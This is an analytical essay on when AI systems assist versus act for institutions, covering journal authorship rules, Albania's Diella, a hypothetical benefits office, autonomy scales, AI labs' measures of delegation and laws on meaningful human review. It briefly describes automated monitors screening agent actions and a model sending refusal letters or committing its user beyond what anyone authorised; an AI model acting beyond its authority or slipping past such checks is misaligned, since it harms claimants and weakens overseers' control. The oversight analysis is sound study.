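Scientific journals have had to apply an answerability test. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a few papers listed it as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. It added that these tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule that year. Authors may use AI, but they must disclose it and answer for the result.

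Under the medical editors' definition, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An AI system may plausibly do much of the research and drafting, but it falls short on accountability. If a reader reports a suspicious figure two years later, the author has to help investigate it. A model that the provider has withdrawn by then cannot help, and one that is still available has no reputation to protect.

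These rules separate contribution from authorship, so a system can influence a paper without being an author. Editors apply the same distinction to people. A technician who ran every experiment but will not vouch for the paper belongs in the acknowledgements.

Agents4Science, an online conference organised by Stanford University researchers in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed humans as co-authors. It also used AI reviewers. Listing the AI as first author made its contribution visible, whereas ordinary journals leave this to a disclosure statement. But it could not make the AI answerable for the paper, so a reader who found a fabricated reference would still have to write to one of the human co-authors.

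### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went further than the conference and appeared to give an AI system a place in its government. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would end corruption in the state's buying of goods and services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information-society agency first built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, which matters in what he called a country of cousins.

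Diella's legal status is much more modest than its title. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* reports that the president did not appoint Diella as one of the ministers. Article 2 of the earlier decree appointing Rama makes him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. CP24 (2025) reported that when journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post. The Albanian Government describes the human ministers swearing an oath on the constitution, and lists Diella only under Rama's responsibilities. The German broadcaster DW concluded that Rama had gained control over an entity with no legal existence.

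Diella's actual powers are harder to establish. Rama had promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", but a year later ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that Diella's role in tenders was unclear and still in development. Diella's work is better documented on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helps people find services and obtain documents. In a video message reported by 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 officially sealed documents since January 2025. These are the government's own figures, and they don't show that Diella has decided any tenders.

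Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also promised losing bidders could follow the process and check it by hand. This would help answerability more than the ministerial title did, if the records show how the systems reached their results and someone has to respond to a bidder who finds a mistake.

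Several disputes have already tested who answers for Diella. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the opposition said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, and ABC Color reports that the case went there. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government and Rama for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as the portal's assistant, never as a minister. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed the main case to continue. The government told DW that the claim had no basis. Bisha had to sue people and public bodies because Diella could not defend the use of her face or pay her.

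The agency that built Diella is under investigation over alleged tender-rigging. This is embarrassing for an anti-corruption project, but it does not show that the system is corrupt. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

A title, authority and answerability therefore need not go together. Rama gave Diella a title, but the reports do not establish that it has exercised authority by awarding a contract in the state's name. The decree makes Rama answerable for setting up and running the system, yet ABC Color reported that no one had been named as legally responsible for Diella. The decree does not remove that worry, because a prime minister can be responsible for running a system without anyone knowing who must justify a particular award. A company that loses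 a tender needs to know which official can explain the result and reverse it if it is wrong.

### Who answers in the four uses

On this view, none of the benefits office's systems is a full participant, because none faces consequences itself. The uses still differ in how much explanation staff can get from the system and how much a person has to supply.

In use A, the system corrects letters and has almost nothing to explain, because the caseworker can account for every sentence. In use B, a summariser may be able to show which passages it relied on, and it can add a note it left out once somebody mentions the note. But a caseworker who has never seen the note has no reason to ask about it, so the office must answer for the omission.

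Use C comes closest to a real exchange of reasons. A caseworker can ask why the system recommends refusal, point out that the March earnings include a back payment, and get a new recommendation before anyone decides the claim. Unlike a bare score, the system meets part of the answerability test if it also keeps its recommendation when objections are baseless.

Use D gives the system the most authority without making it any more answerable. Nobody questions its reasoning before the letter goes out, and at the tribunal someone from the office has to explain the refusal, accept the ruling and pay the claimant. That official can explain the refusal properly only if they can see the file as the system received it.

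## Where assistance ends and acting for an institution begins

Albania's Diella had a minister's title but no documented power to award a contract. An ordinary office is more likely to have the opposite problem, in which software that everyone calls an assistant sends letters or moves money. Since the name is a poor guide, it helps to break the boundary between assisting and acting into four narrower questions:

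- Who starts the task?
- Who chooses the steps?
- Who can commit the institution to the result?
- Who can stop it in time?

A system may start work on its own, choose its own steps or commit an institution to something without doing all three. For decades, payroll programs have started on a schedule and committed employers to paying wages, but they follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A chatbot answering a caseworker's question about housing law may choose every source it reads without committing the office to anything.

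Even the start of a task can be hard to identify. In the benefits office, a caseworker may press a button to have a file summarised, or the software may begin as soon as a claim arrives. In the second arrangement, the claimant starts the software by submitting her form, probably without knowing that she has.

### One system with four permissions

Suppose the office installs one version of a language model and widens its permissions over a year. At first the model can only read files and answer caseworkers' questions. Later it can draft letters and save them in a folder, then send them, and finally start and stop payments.

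Suppose too that the model overlooks the note about the back payment at every stage. If it can only read files, it tells a caseworker that the claimant earns too much, and the caseworker may check. If it can also draft letters, the mistaken refusal stays in a folder until somebody sends it. If it can send letters, the refusal reaches the claimant and the time limit for her appeal starts. If it can stop payments, she may miss her rent before anyone reads the appeal.

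An accuracy test on the same files would give the same score all four times, because the model's capability did not change. The office gave the model more authority by changing a setting. An office therefore cannot tell from a provider's test results whether a system will assist or act, and it can take authority back without making the model worse at reading files.

A model can have the technical permission to commit an office to a decision without the authority to do so. A technician might give the model access to outgoing mail because the drafts folder is on the same server, though no manager approved it to send refusals. If the model sends one, the claimant can't tell that it was unauthorized and will believe that the office has refused her claim.

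Whether anyone can stop the system in time depends on the office's timetable as much as on its software:

time to notice a mistake + time to intervene < time until the result takes effect

Suppose the model refuses a claim at 10 a.m. on Monday, the refusal letter goes out with the 6 p.m. post, and a supervisor reviews the day's unusual refusals at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. She has the authority to stop the letter, but it leaves 15 hours before she sees the refusal. If the office holds each letter for a day, this one leaves at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, and she has nine hours to stop it. At 600 routine claims a month and 20 working days, about 30 letters would be waiting at any time. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship at Davos had the same problem as the supervisor, because he was asleep when he would have had to object.

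### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by their independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later distinguished types of automation as well as levels. The car industry has its own levels of driving automation, which regulators also use.

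For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define each level by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and helps to complete code.
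- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent share out the tasks and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the research, asking the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent, for example to get past a login screen or confirm the format of the report.
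- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log of the agent's activity and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control.

Because the agent is equally capable in all five versions, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how autonomous it should be. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy but low agency if it does sums all day without supervision.

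This distinction shows a gap in the scale when an institution uses it. Permission to send messages or make payments gives the model more agency in this sense, but its level of autonomy can stay the same. An L5 agent with only a calculator commits nobody to anything, while an L1 system that sends a refusal after one click by a caseworker can leave someone without a home. The levels cover who chooses the steps and, in part, who can stop them, but not who can commit the institution.

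The same level name can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Meredith Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scale, "consultant" describes the AI, which plays a substantive role only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. A contract that promised to keep a system at "consultant level" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

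The office's four uses fit the user-role scale roughly as follows.

| Use | Who starts it | Who chooses the steps | Who commits the office | Who can stop it in time | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correcting letters | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker | L1 |
| B: summarising files | Caseworker, or a new file | System selects what to include | Caseworker | Caseworker, if she notices an omission | L1 if on request |
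| C: recommending outcomes | Usually a new file | System assesses the claim | Caseworker | Caseworker | L3 or L4 |
| D: deciding routine claims | A new claim | System | System, under the office's policy | Staff, until the letter leaves | L4 or L5 |

Use B, in which a system summarises every file on arrival and decides which notes matter, is hard to classify. Feng and colleagues let an L1 agent summarise a report when the user asks, but it should not make subjective judgements, such as which sources are more reliable, without an explicit request. The system in Use B does more than that, but it has no power to refuse a claim.

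For use C, the level depends on how the interface involves the caseworker. If the system prompts her to say how a one-off payment should be treated before it recommends anything, she is a consultant. If it presents a completed refusal with a button marked "confirm", she is an approver. Use D is at L4 if the system passes difficult claims to staff, and at L5 if staff can only watch the log and switch the system off. But claimants whose claims the system treats as routine would see no difference between L4 and L5.

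Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or setting, so giving the benefits model access to payments would require a new test. To find the level, testers would first run the agent alone and then increase the user's involvement until the agent passed. Suppose the pass mark is 95 per cent of test claims. The agent gets 89 per cent right alone, 92 per cent when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 96 per cent when it can also consult the user. It passes only with consultation, so its level would be L3.

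However, the test doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability. An agent fails the first round if its designers made it wait for approval or if it gets claims wrong. The result also wouldn't show how the benefits office uses the agent, because managers could let an agent that needs a consultant run with only an observer.

### How AI laboratories measure the shift in their own work

AI companies have started to measure how far their own research has moved from assistance to delegation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads"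 and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so collaboration was still much more common than leading. Anthropic found no area at AL5, which requires a system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

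The word "leads" suggests more authority than the definition contains. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt that starts the task, and the rating does not show whether Claude may put the result into use. A researcher could delegate nearly all the steps of an experiment and still decide whether to act on the result. If the ratings are sound, the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is therefore good evidence of a change in who chooses the steps.

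Anthropic drew the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and says in its own post that its models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the rater is fair, the records may overstate the AI's share, because an agent logs every command it runs, while a researcher's best idea may go unrecorded.

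Surveying staff also has problems. In one risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its employees used a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A better check on the index would be to have outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

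METR has since had much more access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR's findings, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check. Research could speed up this much while people still chose every experiment, so the faster pace doesn't show whether AI is acting for Anthropic or assisting its staff.

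The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it, and automating the process it belongs to. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In the benefits office, the system might decide every claim on an ordinary day. But when a factory closes and 300 people apply with redundancy payments that the rules don't cover, somebody has to notice that the usual procedure no longer fits.

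Anthropic's disclosure also bears on who can stop an agent. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before execution. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A separate system examined activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached people. At this scale, software does almost all the blocking before actions are executed, and people see a very small share of cases afterwards. How well this works depends on how many harmful actions the monitor let through, which the blocking rate does not show.

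In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and adds that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

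That last figure is more useful than the title for drawing the boundary. People had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks, so a success rate alone would have credited the system with work that a person rescued. But the figure covers everything from supplying a password to correcting the whole approach, so an office that copied this measure should also record what each intervention changed.

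### How often users approve and interrupt

The best published data from outside the laboratories are about programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

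Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work done between one prompt and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People who disliked the tool may have given up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may always have been more willing to delegate. Experienced users might also have interrupted more because they were attempting harder work.

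A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. Experts in the subject delegated more at a time than novices, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five. A person who knows exactly what they want can therefore still delegate many steps, by specifying the result and letting the agent decide how to achieve it.

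Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, made by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work, at 67 per cent of calls compared with 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

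Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic often could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Mistakes in software development are also unusually easy to catch and undo. A programmer can test a change before release and restore the earlier version if it fails. A benefits office can reverse a refusal, but by then the claimant may have gone weeks without money. A 40 per cent rate of automatic approval among programmers therefore does not justify caseworkers approving letters automatically.

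### Can anyone read agency off a single system?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption behind all these measures that an observer can examine a system and rate its independence. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular situations, and that it is inseparable from who can hold whom to account. The same system may be an agent to one observer and equipment to another. They cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a model has more agency than last year's, because agency is not a quantity inside the model.

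Timaite and Castelle raise a worry much like Schmitz and Bryson's about ethics sinks, but they trace the problem to the idea that agency is a property that models have to varying degrees.

Researchers who locate agency in the system can answer part of Timaite and Castelle's argument. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, choosing, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has a modest profile, but it differs from a dust particle in a draught regardless of what anyone thinks of either. Facts like these explain behaviour, and observers can discover them.

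However, an institution cannot use such a profile to tell where assistance ends and acting on its behalf begins. The benefits model had the same capacities when it was only allowed to read files as when it was allowed to stop payments. The relational account is right on this point, because the model's position among caseworkers, managers and claimants had changed.

An office has to decide whether to switch on the payment permission before it can know whether staff and claimants will come to regard the model as an agent, and their views may differ anyway. The four questions let it distinguish assistance from acting for the office without a theory of agency. They concern relations between the system and people, so someone who accepts Timaite and Castelle's argument can use them too. The most important question is who can commit the office, because an output that commits the office becomes its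 own act towards someone outside. Who can stop the output in time matters nearly as much, since a person's power to commit the office means little if the result takes effect before she can use it.

The test for whether an AI system acts for an institution is narrower than the legal tests for whether it influences a decision. A summary that changes a decision may deserve safeguards even though the system that wrote it never acts for the institution.

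### Evidence that an assistant is acting

The most revealing test is what happens when nobody acts. A system is assisting if its draft stays in the folder until a caseworker sends it, but it is acting for the office if the letter goes out after 48 hours unless somebody objects, whatever the supplier calls it. Managers often add such timers for innocent reasons, such as preventing a holiday backlog.

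Suppose the office's "caseworker assistant" drafts 1,000 letters in a month. According to the logs, caseworkers edited 150, approved 550 unchanged and never opened the other 300, which the timer sent. The office can't call those 300 letters assisted decisions, since no one took part in them after the system finished. The 550 are harder to classify, because caseworkers may have read them closely and agreed, or clicked without reading. To tell the difference, the office would need logs that record more than the click.

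Someone investigating the office should also look at the system's account in the mail and payment software. Its permissions may be wider than the manual describes, or it may use a caseworker's login, so that its letters are recorded as hers. The investigator should also check when tasks start, because a system that opens files at three in the morning is doing so without a caseworker's request.

A drill can test whether anyone can stop the system. The office puts an obviously mistaken refusal in a test file, tells no one on duty and measures how long someone takes to stop the letter. If the letter would have gone out before then, staff can't stop the system in practice, even if the rules say they can. The office should repeat the drill on a busy Friday and during the holidays, when the fewest people are watching.

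## Whether human review keeps a decision human

Caseworkers approved 550 of the assistant's 1,000 letters without changes, and the office records all 550 as human decisions. Most institutions likewise call a system assistance because a person signs off on its output. The accuracy of that description depends on how well the person reviews the output. If caseworkers would sign almost anything the system recommended, use C would differ from use D mainly because a person could be blamed for the decision.

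The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022 he argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the requirement makes officials more willing to adopt flawed systems because somebody appears to be in control. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they relied on it. Newer laws contain much more detail about the reviewer but still little about such evidence.

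### What the law requires of a reviewer

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban on such decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards.

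The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers may make regulations about what counts. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limits and the authority to change the decision, and should consider the data behind it. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and for every person concerned. Spot checks aren't enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, since the designer never considers the individual case. The ICO still listed its guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for a statutory code.

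The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Because caseworkers had 48 hours to open them, the 300 letters that the timer sent would count as human decisions under this test, though not under the ordinary one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to examine each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two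 people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 14, overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of putting this psychological concept into a statute. A caseworker who knows about automation bias may still rely too much on the system's suggestions when there are 50 files to finish by Friday.

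California's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The rules do not apply to a decision if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

In Colorado, people can ask for a review after a system has materially influenced a decision against them. The Colorado General Assembly requires a trained reviewer who can modify or override the decision, considers "relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". The reference to primary evidence is valuable because it would lead a reviewer in the benefits office to read the file, which contains the note about the back payment, and not just the summary. But the office has to offer the review only "to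 the extent commercially reasonable", so a business could argue that careful reading is too expensive.

| | Competence | Information | Power to overturn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | Able to interpret the output and understand its limits | Can disregard, reverse or stop | No minimum |
| UK draft guidance | Training and qualifications | Data and factors behind the decision | Authority to alter the decision | Before it takes effect; no minimum |
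| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Output and other relevant information | Authority to change the decision | No minimum |
| Colorado | Training in the review | Primary evidence and the main factors behind the output | Can modify or override | No minimum |

All four laws require a reviewer to have competence, information and the power to overturn the decision. None sets a minimum review time, although a reviewer can't consider primary evidence without time to open it. A regulator could infer a minimum from the length of the files, but an office can't determine in advance from these laws how much review is enough.

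The laws differ more in what happens once review counts as meaningful. In the UK, someone subject to a significant, solely automated decision is entitled to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the office's caseworkers are meaningfully involved, those particular safeguards no longer apply. So if the office wrongly classes a caseworker's two-minute glance at a claimant's file as meaningful, she may get less protection than a claimant whose file nobody opened. California's rules create a similar temptation to count cursory review as meaningful. Colorado avoids this because the right to review depends on the system's influence on the decision, regardless of how the decision was first reviewed.

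Some evidence suggests that organisations overrate their own human review. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* summarises the ICO's findings from more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, and reports that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is across the economy. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

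Getting the classification wrong can be expensive. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine that followed complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts fully automatically when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and that drivers lost income as a result. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. A fine of this size gives companies a strong reason to put a person at the end of the process, but the experiments on whether that person changes anything are not encouraging.

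### What professionals do with bad advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination.

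Using the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, which the reviewers had failed to do, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), a summary from the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The professionals may not have been careless. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who sees one application at a time may have no way to detect it. In a strong field, a recommendation to reject a qualified woman looks much like any other recommendation to reject. The finding is therefore good evidence that case-by-case review does not correct a biased system, but weaker evidence about whether reviewers catch errors they could find by reading the file.

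In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded correctly about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent, and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

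The radiologists had the original image, the training to read it and full authority to disagree. Their review satisfied most of what the four laws require, yet even the best group misgraded more than half of the misleading cases. Some of those images may have been hard to grade even without a suggestion, so automation bias may not explain every mistake. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

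### Two minutes or fifteen

Suppose that in use C the system makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and 80 are wrong. Caseworkers check them all.

2 minutes each: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 minutes ≈ 33 hours

15 minutes each: 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 minutes = 250 hours

If 20 caseworkers share the work, the quick check takes each of them an hour and forty minutes a month, and the longer one takes twelve and a half hours. Neither check involves reading the full file. Reading every file in full would take 1,000 hours at an hour per file, and the office would then have gained little from the system.

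If the quick check catches 30 per cent of the 80 errors, caseworkers correct 24 and miss 56. The rates from the mammography experiment provide some context for the 30 per cent assumption, though reviewing a benefit file is different from reading an X-ray.

| Share of errors caught | Caught | Left standing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 19.8% (inexperienced radiologists) | 16 | 64 |
| 24.8% (moderately experienced) | 20 | 60 |
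| 30% (assumed for the office) | 24 | 56 |
| 45.5% (very experienced) | 36 | 44 |

Discussions of oversight tend to leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. The other 920 recommendations are correct. If caseworkers wrongly overturn 3 per cent of them, they add about 28 errors while removing 24, and the month ends with 84 wrong decisions instead of 80, even though caseworkers caught nearly a third of the system's mistakes. This happens more easily when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn. In the mammography experiment, radiologists departed from a correct suggested grade about a fifth of the time. Grading on a scale leaves more room for disagreement than granting or refusing a claim, so the office should do better than that, but if caseworkers wrongly overturn more than 2.6 per cent of correct recommendations,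 they will add more errors than they remove.

Suppose a fifteen-minute check catches 70 per cent of the errors without wrongly overturning any more decisions. It would catch 56 errors, 32 more than the quick check, and take about 217 extra hours. Each additional correction would take just under seven hours, or about €270 if an hour of a caseworker's time costs €40, which is far less than a €3,000 benefit. The 70 per cent is invented, however, and caseworkers given fifteen minutes may take longer to agree without catching more errors.

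### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of code review, which show what happens when AI increases the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

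Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The main estimate is that adopting and using the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Human review gave way:

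| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, and reviewers still approved about half of them without commenting. A typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting as before.

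He and colleagues found that the merge rate and the share of pull requests undoing earlier changes both fell slightly. The merge rate can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a reviewer who approves without reading also produces a merge. The share of reversals is better evidence, since careless approval should let through more code that somebody later has to remove. But it counts only faults that people noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Reversals per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times the earlier level, and their share fell because the number of other pull requests rose faster.

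The figures fit several explanations. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had rarely caught anything, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. Perhaps the faults are still in the code, making it harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out other harms.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge. The volume of work seems to have reduced human review more than any special trust in AI did. The same could happen in a benefits office if managers use an AI system to raise the number of files each caseworker must finish, even if caseworkers' attitudes stay the same.

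Public software projects vary widely in how often code is reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use met that standard, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it has more to do with who submits the code than with AI. Review was much less common in other samples. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in popular projects, and agents wrote most of the recorded review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of merged pull requests by a person working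 with AI had no outside review or comment.

A missing record does not prove that nobody looked. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without a word.

### Conditions under which review can work

Review can still be useful. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In the invented month, even the quick check corrects 24 decisions if caseworkers leave the right ones alone. Review also has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A claimant may reasonably want a person to have considered her circumstances, even if the decision stays the same.

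To make caseworkers more likely to use their own judgement, an office could have them reach a provisional view before they see the system's recommendation, so that they have something to compare it with. This takes more time, and the office would have to test whether it helps. Caseworkers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, as the ICO advised, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If they have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the system, agreeing takes less work.

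The office can catch more errors in the same amount of time if caseworkers spend longer on the files where errors are more likely. Suppose it can pick out 200 files with handwritten notes, one-off payments or missing documents, and that these contain 60 of the 80 wrong recommendations. Caseworkers spend fifteen minutes on each of these files and catch 70 per cent of the errors in them. They spend two minutes on each of the other 800 and catch 30 per cent.

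time: (200 × 15) + (800 × 2) = 4,600 minutes ≈ 77 hours

errors caught: (0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × 20) = 48

The office gets 48 corrections in 77 hours, compared with 56 in 250 hours if it spends fifteen minutes on every file. The ICO is considering something similar for AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging way to manage such agents.

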